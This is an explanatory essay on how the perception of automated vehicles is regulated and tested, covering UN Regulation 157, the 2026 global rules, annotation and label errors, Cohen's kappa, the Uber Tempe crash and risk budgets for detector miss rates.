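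The direct way to validate such a model would be to compare its braking with the recorded braking of real drivers responding to cut-ins. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* examines a different weakness, the simplified traffic in which the models run. Regulation 157 describes each scenario with a few parameters, such as the initial gap and the speeds, whereas real drivers change speed and direction continuously. The study ran the driver models on scenarios taken from real-world traffic data and on simplified versions of the same scenarios. The effect of the simplification depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criterion for passing. Whether a modelled driver could have prevented a crash therefore depends partly on how the scenario is described. The study does not show whether real people react as quickly as the models do.

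In both models, the driver always sees the other car. The first model treats perception only as a 0.4-second delay, so the driver never mistakes the car for something else. That is reasonable for a large vehicle a few metres ahead, but it means the benchmark has no human error rate to compare with a classifier's misses.

### What the regulation tests about perception

Regulation 157 has separate requirements for sensing. The manufacturer declares a forward detection range, which is the distance at which the system "can reliably recognise a target" and generate a control signal, allowing for sensors that deteriorate with age. The range must be at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and at least 150 metres for 130 km/h. The regulation bases these values on braking at 5 m/s². A car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h at that rate, so the 150-metre range leaves about 20 metres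 to spare, which the car covers in just over half a second at full speed.

The system must cover the full width of the neighbouring lanes. If it can change lanes, it must monitor traffic up to 9 metres to each side. The technical service checks on a test track that the car detects a road user at or beyond the declared distance. Hoss and colleagues report that the original regulation also called for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the minimum field of view. The technical service chooses and varies the details, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to one known test.

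These tests do measure perception, but they mostly establish where the system can detect something and provide little evidence of how often it fails. A car that detects a motorcycle at 50 metres in a handful of runs could still miss one motorcycle in a hundred. The regulation comes closer to addressing this problem in a clause on perception malfunctions that occur without any component failing, the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. Under this clause, a single such malfunction "should not induce hazardous event". The clause uses "should" rather than "shall", but the manufacturer must still demonstrate its design strategy to the technical service. A car might meet this by using radar to confirm what the camera detects.

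One clause of the regulation applies a human standard directly to perception. After a collision, the system must respond if a competent and careful driver "could be expected" to recognise that a collision had happened. Systems can fail to recognise a collision correctly, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after its software misidentified the type of impact. But the clause provides no method for measuring what a competent and careful driver would recognise.

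### The global rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorway-like roads. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. It adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation is for countries that use type approval, and the Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

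Neither the draft UN Regulation nor the Global Technical Regulation was automatically in force by early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation needs national legislation or rules to take effect. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start incorporating all or part of it, and a country that finds it cannot do so must give the reason in writing.

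The UN Regulation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but it qualifies this as "a general concept", according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, monitor its vehicles after release, and run a safety management system, which covers how the company handles risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed Global Technical Regulation, lists the same elements and adds that testing must combine simulation, test tracks and real roads.

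Japan's representative, presenting drafts of these rules in March 2026, explained that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach resembles UL 4600, except that somebody outside the company reviews the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) identifies the reviewer as the approval authority under the UN Regulation and, depending on the country, a designated assessor under the Global Technical Regulation.

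The manufacturer has to work out what a careful driver would do. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept, taking account of national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver, such as a simulated driver or data on a population of drivers, with a set of behaviours expected of a careful driver, or with both. The guidance would not presume any of these approaches to be better. The document was still under revision in spring 2026, and a refined version was expected to go to the UN working party in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

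### The dispute over the careful driver

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, told NHTSA in February that the human comparison "lacks objective measurement criteria". The draft did not define the baseline or specify how a manufacturer would show that its system matched it. The Alliance supported adopting the regulation but asked for measurable criteria tied to particular scenarios. It also objected to a clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be obscured and other people are unpredictable.

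The complaint about measurement is fair, even though carmakers have an obvious interest in rules they can be sure of passing. Two companies could choose different reference drivers, and the one that chose the less capable driver would have an easier case to make. The Alliance's alternative also has a drawback. Regulation 157 sets precise numbers for only three motorway situations, and a regulator would need many more to cover a city street.

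People also disagree about whether the level is right. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three standards for Britain: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 now calls for safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the Department for Transport proposes to require only that they be equally safe. It argues that this standard is already above the average, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

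The department also commissioned six public workshops. Participants gave the benchmark moderate support, and more once they understood that it was higher than an average driver's standard, but many found the phrase ambiguous. They tended to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. Britain's driving examiners have been taking a similar approach with the country's vehicle approval agency, adapting the driving-test framework into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. This makes the benchmark easier to understand, but such a list does not include an error rate for pedestrian-detection software.

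### Aviation asks how the software was made

Car regulators can start by assessing the finished vehicle because people have some idea of what a careful driver does. Aviation authorities have traditionally relied more on evidence about how a system was developed. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement through the design and code to the tests. They cannot do this for a learned classifier because nobody has a complete specification of what it should recognise, the same reason Salay and Czarnecki gave for cars.

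Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* for a working group that included Airbus, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. They point out that learning is a random process, whereas conventional programs are essentially deterministic. A learned component also gets its behaviour from data, so reviewing every line of the code that runs it would reveal little about whether it recognises a runway.

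The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". It uses evidence about the learning process to make up for the missing link between specification and code. In guidance from 2024, EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, keep test data separate from training data, and justify their predictions of how well the model will perform on inputs it has not seen. It also distinguishes explanations for the engineers and investigators who examine a system from explanations for the pilots or controllers who use it. The aviation standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE jointly addressed the same problem in ARP6983/ED-324, which is meant to give developers a recognised process for certifying aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning.

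Performance on unseen inputs, which engineers call generalisation, is the hardest of these to prove. Delseny and colleagues divide the error of a learned model into three parts. Suppose a developer trains a network to find runways in camera images:

- The approximation error arises because even the best network of the chosen design may be unable to represent the correct answer for every image.
- The estimation error arises because the training images are only a sample. If few of them show wet runways at dusk, the best network for those images will not be the best one for real approaches.
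- The optimisation error arises because training may stop at a network that is not the best available even for those images.

A larger network can reduce the first error and longer training can reduce the third, but neither makes up for missing photographs of wet runways. Much of the argument therefore has to rely on evidence about the data. Human judgement enters through the image labels, as it does under AMLAS.

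Delseny and colleagues consider only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze before the system enters service. This excludes software that keeps learning in flight, for which evidence about a fixed dataset would soon become outdated.

### Testing what the car does or what it sees

The road benchmarks mostly assess driving. Suppose an automated car stops for a pedestrian dummy on a test track. The classifier may have recognised a pedestrian, or it may have labelled the dummy a traffic cone and the car stopped because its planner stops for anything in the lane. The camera software may also have missed the dummy while the radar detected it. The car passes in all three cases. In the second case, it could still fail when a real pedestrian waits at the kerb, because the planner would predict that a "cone" will stay where it is and would not prepare for the person to step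 out.

Hoss and colleagues cite a similar point from an NHTSA testing framework. Testing perception outputs can show at what range a car detects obstacles, whether it classifies them correctly and whether it gets their size and position right, which often can't be determined from the car's path alone. After a failure, a developer also has to know whether the car detected the obstacle poorly or responded to it poorly in order to fix the right part. The public recall report on Waymo's collisions with chains and gates did not distinguish between the two.

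The argument for judging a vehicle's behaviour is that classification errors injure people only when the vehicle acts on them. Many errors are harmless, such as classifying a van as a truck or missing a pedestrian who is walking away on the far side of a fence. A rule that penalised all errors equally would push developers to improve scores that have little to do with safety. Behavioural rules also leave engineers free to change the design. Some driving software uses a single network to plan a path from camera images, and may have no list of objects for a regulator to inspect.

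Good results on the road are also strong evidence of safety. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than for human drivers. If those figures hold up, passengers have little reason to care whether the software confuses vans with trucks.

But a regulator has to decide before a new system has driven 56.7 million miles, and it cannot stage every situation on a track. Perception tests help because a developer can run a classifier on recordings of thousands of pedestrians, including children and wheelchair users who may never appear in a driving test, without endangering anyone. The British driving test is almost entirely about behaviour, but it begins with an eyesight check, and a candidate who cannot read a number plate 20 metres away fails before driving. The detection-range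 tests in Regulation 157 are roughly equivalent to this check. They would be more convincing if they also measured how often the system misclassifies objects well within its range.

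## Categories, labels and disagreement between annotators

Developers need correct labels before they can count misclassifications. To produce them, they draw up a list of categories, write rules for applying it (the annotation specification), pay annotators to label recordings by those rules, and then check some of the labels.

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues built a detector to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, they write that "the training data represent the specification". This is a fair description of practice, although Salay and Czarnecki's objection to using examples as a specification still applies. The way annotators labelled a case such as a man crouching to tie his shoe is often the most detailed record of what the developers wanted.

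### The category list

Category lists for driving can be short. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public image collections that researchers use to compare detectors. Their new labels covered seven classes of object in KITTI and eight in Cityscapes, both collections of street scenes, compared with 80 in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

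A category list has to suit the place where the car will drive. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) report that one research head in the European car industry had worked with a list that lacked trams because it came from the United States. Annotators using such a list can label a tram as a bus or leave it unlabelled, and either choice teaches the classifier something false.

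In *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)*, Koopman (2020) suggests measuring how often a vehicle meets something not on its list. If this happens every hour, the list probably needs more work before release. He also notes that telling pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users apart matters for predicting how they will move.

### How changing labels misled a car in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had recorded. The software's categories included vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for unknown objects. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the system tracked her until the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

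| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
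| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its category. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally follow that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect some positions, it expected her to travel along the lane like traffic.

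Labeling her correctly might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. Most drivers expect people to cross away from crosswalks sometimes, but the software's rules for pedestrians did not include that expectation.

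The car was about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at 44.8 mph. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with the deceleration increasing by no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment would have let it stop without an emergency manoeuvre.

Several other things went wrong. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact. When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because the company was worried about false alarms. The software was also designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a collision, even to soften the impact.

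After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This seems the right repair, because a person's past positions don't depend on how the software labels her. A test that checked only whether the system had detected something would have missed this problem, because it would have counted the system as successful from 5.6 seconds before impact.

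### Is a person on a scooter a pedestrian?

Once the categories have names, annotators need rules for using them. They have to know whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and whether to draw a box around someone when only their legs show beneath a parked van. If so, they also need to know whether the box should cover only the legs or the whole person.

Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and sorted the problems they described into 18 types. A university researcher recalled that annotators disagreed about whether a pedestrian on a scooter was "relevant" because the guidelines had never strictly defined the term.

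Writing more rules also causes problems. A perception expert at an annotation company told the interviewers that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand a set of guidelines. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) seems to report on the same interviews, since the two papers list the same interviewees. In that paper, a data scientist says it is contradictory to want guidelines that are concise and also cover every detail. A quality expert says that the more closely people define the rare cases, the more exceptions they find.

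Some of the trouble arises because annotators aren't told what the labels are for. A machine learning expert had often heard annotators say they could do better if they knew. For emergency braking, a scooter rider can count as a pedestrian, because the system needs to detect that someone is in the way. Software that predicts where people will be in two seconds has to distinguish the two, because a scooter can go several times faster than someone on foot. The purpose also affects how annotators should draw bounding boxes. One interviewee warned that underestimating an object's size causes problems for collision avoidance.

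Yet this information easily gets lost before it reaches the annotators. A carmaker writes the requirements and one or more suppliers pass them on, so the final instructions may be incomplete or altered. These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problem that occur, but they cannot establish how common each one is because they covered only 20 people, chosen for their expertise.

Some objects allow a more precise rule. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) wrote requirements for software that detects lane markings on an American highway. They set a threshold of 30 centimetres to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint that the software might mistake for a marking. They expect to refine the number through testing, but annotators who can measure an object can apply the threshold consistently.

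### People in high-visibility clothing

*RE for AI in Practice* mentions another unclear case, whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. If the specification leaves this open, some annotators will label workers as pedestrians and others won't, and the classifier will learn from inconsistent labels. If the specification excludes workers, the training data may contain hardly any pedestrians in reflective jackets.

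In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman reports a failure of this sort that his team found. An early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. He says such a gap can cause a system to classify anything yellow as a road sign.

Tests of cars on sale have found related failures, although they measured braking, not the classifier's output. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested the automatic emergency brakes on three 2023 models. Each car drove at 25 mph in the dark towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path. The tests varied the dummy's clothing and the level of street lighting. When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs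 and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down. When it wore plain black under the recommended lighting, the Honda lost 39% of its speed on average and the Mazda 84%. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

By contrast, the strips help human drivers because they move with the arms and legs, in a pattern people quickly recognise as somebody walking. IIHS does not know why two of the systems failed. The classifier may have lacked examples, or the reflections may have disturbed the sensors before classification.

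The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers tests of four newer cars with a dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers that road workers commonly wear. In daylight, the clothing never worsened the systems' performance and sometimes improved it. At night, its effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The problem therefore still existed in the 2025 model year, though not in every car.

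Kurzidem and colleagues list fire protection suits and uniforms among the things that can make a detector overlook a person in a factory. Annotators would label anyone wearing them as a person without hesitation, so human expectation is clear, and a check on whether annotators agree with each other would reveal no problem.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To check labels, a developer can give the same objects to two annotators and count how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one category is much more common than the other, because two people who mostly answer "pedestrian" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

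κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of objects on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 100 road users:

| | Ben: pedestrian | Ben: cyclist |
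|---|---|---|
| **Anna: pedestrian** | 85 | 5 |
| **Anna: cyclist** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each of them answers "pedestrian" 90% of the time. By chance they would both say "pedestrian" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the objects and both say "cyclist" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The low value reflects a real problem, since they agree on only five of the 15 objects that at least one of them labelled "cyclist".

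If they had instead agreed on 45 pedestrians and 45 cyclists, with the same ten disagreements, *p*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8, while raw agreement would still be 90%. Saeeda and colleagues mistakenly equate a kappa of 0.8 with 80% agreement when they describe how two of them coded the interviews. A kappa of 0.8 always means that raw agreement is above 80%, by an amount that depends on the mix of categories. A safety case that reports kappa should also give that mix.

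Kappa measures agreement, not correctness, so two annotators who misread a rule in the same way will still score well. It also requires a fixed set of objects for both annotators to label. If neither of them noticed a child behind a hedge, the child is not in that set, and missing her does not change kappa. Error consistency, which compares a classifier's mistakes with people's, uses the same correction for chance as kappa.

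### How many labels are wrong

Missing objects are the main problem. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled their four collections in stages. Annotators first marked every point where an object of a given class might be, and others added any points they had missed. Annotators then drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people chose its class or said they could not tell. To check the labels, experts reviewed a sample of the images (for Cityscapes, all 500 validation images) and counted the visible objects missing from each set of labels.

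| Collection | Missing from the original labels | Missing after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The figure for KITTI overstates the problem because the dataset's creators marked some regions as "don't care" and deliberately left the objects there unlabelled, but the experts counted them anyway. Many of the other missing objects are tiny. When Penquitt and colleagues considered only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most annotators, the missing ones amounted to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Wrong classes were rarer, at 1.2% and 0.1%.

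*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of the pedestrian annotations in KITTI were missing or inaccurate. KITTI is a public research dataset, and a carmaker may well take more care with its own data. Still, developers who rely on such datasets as evidence inherit their errors, and ISO/PAS 8800 would require them to analyse how those errors could affect safety.

Whether an annotation counts as a mistake can depend on what it is used to test. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports 39 wrong annotations in KITTI's test data, including a van labelled as a car. Others were boxes around objects that were almost completely hidden from the camera, though they may have been present in the 3D data. Such a box is wrong for testing whether a camera classifier matches what a person would see in the image, but it could be right for testing whether the vehicle as a whole detects the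 object.

Suggested labels can also influence annotators. In the relabelling project, annotators saw a suggested class for each object, and Penquitt and colleagues compared their answers with a small set collected without suggestions. Annotators leaned towards the suggested class for Pascal VOC and for COCO's kitchen objects, but the effect was weak or absent in KITTI. In the interviews by Saeeda and colleagues, a researcher complained that annotators had trusted automatic labelling tools too much and approved whatever labels they produced. Where that happens, the reference labels partly record the output of other software.

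### What wrong labels do to a test

Take a test with 100,000 images in which a classifier has to say whether a pedestrian is present. Suppose it is wrong on 100 of them, a true error rate of 0.1%, and the reference labels are wrong on 1,000, or 1%. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, they will coincide on about one image. With only two possible answers, the classifier and the label then agree, and the test counts a wrong answer as right. The test records an error wherever exactly one of them is wrong:

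measured error = *e*(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *e*)

where *e* is the classifier's true error rate and *w* the share of wrong labels. This gives 99 + 999 = 1,098 recorded errors, or about 1.1%. The measured rate is eleven times the true one, and 91% of the recorded errors are the annotators' mistakes.

A larger test would not help, because it would only measure the 1.1% more precisely. Subtracting the label errors works if the developer knows their rate very accurately. If an audit narrowed that rate only to between 0.8% and 1.2%, the classifier's true error rate could be anything from zero to 0.3%, and the developer could not tell whether it met a safety requirement of 0.1%.

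The lane-marking requirements of Shahbeigi and colleagues are subject to the same limit. They require a precision above 0.995, so fewer than one in 200 reported markings may be false. If annotators overlooked 1% of the real markings, a perfect detector would still report them, the test would count those reports as false, and the detector would fail with a precision of 0.99.

Label errors matter less when the aim is to choose between detectors. Penquitt and colleagues found that switching to the better labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same. But a safety case has to show that an error rate is below some limit, which a high ranking cannot show.

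The obvious remedy is to have people recheck the 1,098 images where the classifier and the label disagree, which takes far less work than checking 100,000. In this example, it would leave about one error undiscovered. Because people readily accept suggestions, reviewers would need to judge each image without seeing the label or the classifier's answer. They would also need to be accurate, since *From Label Error Detection to Correction* warns that poor-quality correction may introduce more errors than it fixes. Software can also search for suspicious labels, but in the same study it missed up to 66% of the label errors.

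The remedy also depends on the classifier's mistakes being unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, which is doubtful if the same annotators labelled both the training and test images under the same rules. In the worst case, the classifier has learned all their habits, so it repeats each of their 1,000 mistakes in the test set and adds 100 of its own. The measured error rate is then 0.1%, although the true rate is 1.1%, and a review of the disagreements finds only the classifier's own 100 errors. To find the other 1,000, the developer needs new labels from people who do not share the first group's habits or instructions.

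### Whose answer counts

Sometimes there is no right label, although the term "wrong label" has so far assumed one. Suppose 11 annotators label a distant figure pushing a bicycle, and seven choose "pedestrian" while four choose "cyclist". The developer has to decide what to put in the reference labels.

If most of 11 annotators label a figure "pedestrian" and four label it "cyclist", a majority vote makes the reference label "pedestrian". This works well if the four were careless. But it treats a close call like a unanimous one, and a classifier that answers "cyclist" is penalized as much as one that answers "lamp post". The consequences can be worse when annotators disagree about whether anyone is there. If four of the 11 see a man between two parked cars at night, a majority vote leaves him out of the reference labels, and reporting him counts as a false positive. Since missing a person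 is usually worse than braking for a shadow, a safety test could reasonably require the detector to report anyone whom three or four of the 11 can see.

**An expert ruling** suits disagreements about the rules, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. One person should settle the question for the whole dataset and write the answer into the specification. An expert helps less when the figure is a blur 20 pixels high. In *RE for AI in Practice*, an annotation company's quality expert describes supervisors who change an annotation because they interpret it differently, which replaces one opinion with another. Experts are also scarce because annotation is poorly paid.

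**Keeping the spread** means recording the figure as 64% pedestrian and 36% cyclist. Penquitt and colleagues did this, collecting 11 more answers in ambiguous cases, and adapted average precision to compare a detector's scores with the spread of human answers. By this measure, a detector that scores the figure as 99% cyclist is more confident than people are. The study found that current detectors do not match human perception well in this respect. Keeping the spread gives the most faithful record of what people think, but it requires at least 11 answers for every object, while many projects pay for one. A pass/fail test also still needs a rule for which answers are acceptable when people split seven to four.

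Annotators can avoid the choice by using a broader category that all 11 would accept. *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences* (Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for finding perception failures in street scenes and uses the category "vulnerable road user", which can cover both pedestrians and cyclists. However, this label gives the planner less information about how fast the figure might move.

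A developer could combine these options by keeping all the answers, sending disagreements about definitions to an expert, and using the broader category where the image itself is unclear. Safety then depends on how the car treats that category. Uber's software had a very broad category, "other", and assumed that anything in it would stay still. A planner that receives the label "vulnerable road user" would have to allow for a person who might walk or ride into the road.

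## From vehicle hazards to error limits and test volume

A car can drive safely with a classifier that makes mistakes if the rest of the software can compensate for them. The tracker links detections from one frame to the next, so if a detector misses a parked van in one frame and finds it again a tenth of a second later, the tracker retains the van's last position in between. If the misses continue, the tracker eventually drops the van and the planner treats the lane as clear. The error rate a developer can accept therefore depends on the vehicle's speed, brakes and tracker as well as on the classifier.

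A safety case has to connect these two levels. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, complain that published examples leave a gap between them. One template they cite has a top-level claim about crashes per million miles and a lower-level claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it doesn't show how the 87% affects the number of crashes. They propose their own template to fill the gap.

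### From a crash to a pattern of misperceptions

The template describes errors as misperception patterns. A pattern can cover a single frame, such as "misses a vehicle within 20 metres", or a stretch of driving, such as "misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames". Whether a pattern is hazardous depends on the situation. Missing an oncoming car for a second can cause a crash if the automated car is waiting to turn left across its path, but not if a barrier separates the two.

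Developers take the situations from the vehicle's hazard analysis. For each one they work out which sequences of errors could cause a crash, discard the harmless patterns, and limit the risk from the rest:

crash risk ≤ how often the situation arises × chance of the hazardous pattern when it does × chance that the pattern ends in a crash

The total risk from misperception is at most the sum of the risks in each listed situation, plus an allowance for situations that nobody listed. A developer can set a target for the total and divide it among the situations as a "risk budget", or start with measured error rates and add them up.

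The allowance for unlisted situations is hard to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest using an NHTSA list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the allowance on the remaining 0.6%. As they acknowledge, this assumes that data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated cars. That seems doubtful after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because of its programmed response to a collision. A list of crashes by human drivers is unlikely to include such an event.

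### Braking for a stopped car

Salay and colleagues work through the example of an automated car driving through a small city at up to 40 km/h. Its detector, PointPillars, finds objects in lidar data at ten frames a second. When the car comes up behind a stopped car, it should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 metres behind it. From 40 km/h, it has to start braking about 35 metres away and takes about 55 frames to stop.

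Suppose the detector loses the stopped car on the way. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so until then the car keeps braking. Then the planner treats the road as clear and may accelerate. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the worst moment for this to happen, which is 19.65 metres from the stopped car. With their values of 3.02 m/s² for acceleration and 2.86 m/s² for emergency braking, the next half-second goes like this:

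| Time since the tracker dropped the car | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 29 km/h | 19.7 m | 11.0 m |
| 0.4 s (4 frames) | 33 km/h | 16.2 m | 14.6 m |
| 0.5 s (5 frames) | 34 km/h | 15.3 m | 15.6 m |

After five frames the car can no longer stop in time, even if the detector finds the stopped car again. A crash therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

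Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 10% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance of missing it in 14 given frames in a row is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. A run of 14 could start at any of 42 points in the approach, so one would occur in fewer than one in two trillion approaches. By this calculation, a detector that misses one frame in ten is more than good enough.

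Salay and colleagues are more cautious. Some sequences with gaps in them are dangerous too, so they count any 14 misses among the 55 frames and treat every such approach as a crash. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one frame, the chance of this pattern is at most

P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 14 to 55

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. For a miss rate of 10%, this gives about one approach in 1,200. The detector is the same as before, but the broader pattern makes the estimated risk about two billion times higher.

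They then tested the real detector on KITTI frames that had a car ahead. They treated crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) separately because they expected more misses there. To allow for sampling error in the measured miss rate *m*, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, *m* + 2.58 √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*), where *N* is the number of frames.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
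|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on approaches with 14 or more misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. If the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as Salay and colleagues assume, that allows up to one crash every 5,000 km, which would be far too many for a car on sale. But the limit is deliberately pessimistic, and testing on more crowded scenes could lower it. Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of driving but contribute 89% of the calculated risk, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their share is so high because the test included only 67 crowded frames, too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the overall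 limit would fall to about one crash in 90,000 approaches without any change to the detector.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

These figures assume that frames are independent, but frames usually aren't. At ten frames a second, consecutive images of a stopped car are nearly identical. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network that no longer learns always gives the same response to the same input. If it fails to recognise a car in one frame because of the car's shape, it will probably fail in the next frame for the same reason.

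Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses in successive frames are not always independent. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. The cause of the miss also matters, because rain can disturb each frame separately, whereas a car's poorly reflecting surface stays the same throughout the approach. They therefore want separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

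This could greatly change the result. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises, those cars alone would cause a crash in one approach in 1,000, ten times the limit that Salay and colleagues calculated. Yet they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to a 5% miss rate, and a test of 1,546 frames would probably include just one or two of them.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also write that a systematic failure, caused for example by a gap in the training data, can persist with certainty until somebody fixes it. Developers cannot deal with such a failure through probabilities alone, so they have to eliminate it. If they find a reproducible failure during validation, they have to repeat the safety process.

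### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If one image in 100 contains a pedestrian, a classifier that never reports a pedestrian is 99% accurate. Its recall, the share of pedestrians it detects, is zero. But recall gives a person on a distant pavement the same weight as a person in front of the car, and so does mean average precision, the combined measure in Hawkins's stop-sign example.

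The measure in the stopped-car example is much narrower. It uses only frames with a vehicle ahead and counts only failures to detect that vehicle. A detector could miss half the cars parked in side streets and still get a perfect score. This is reasonable because missing those cars does not make the automated car hit the one in front. Pulling out of a side street is a different situation and needs its own measure.

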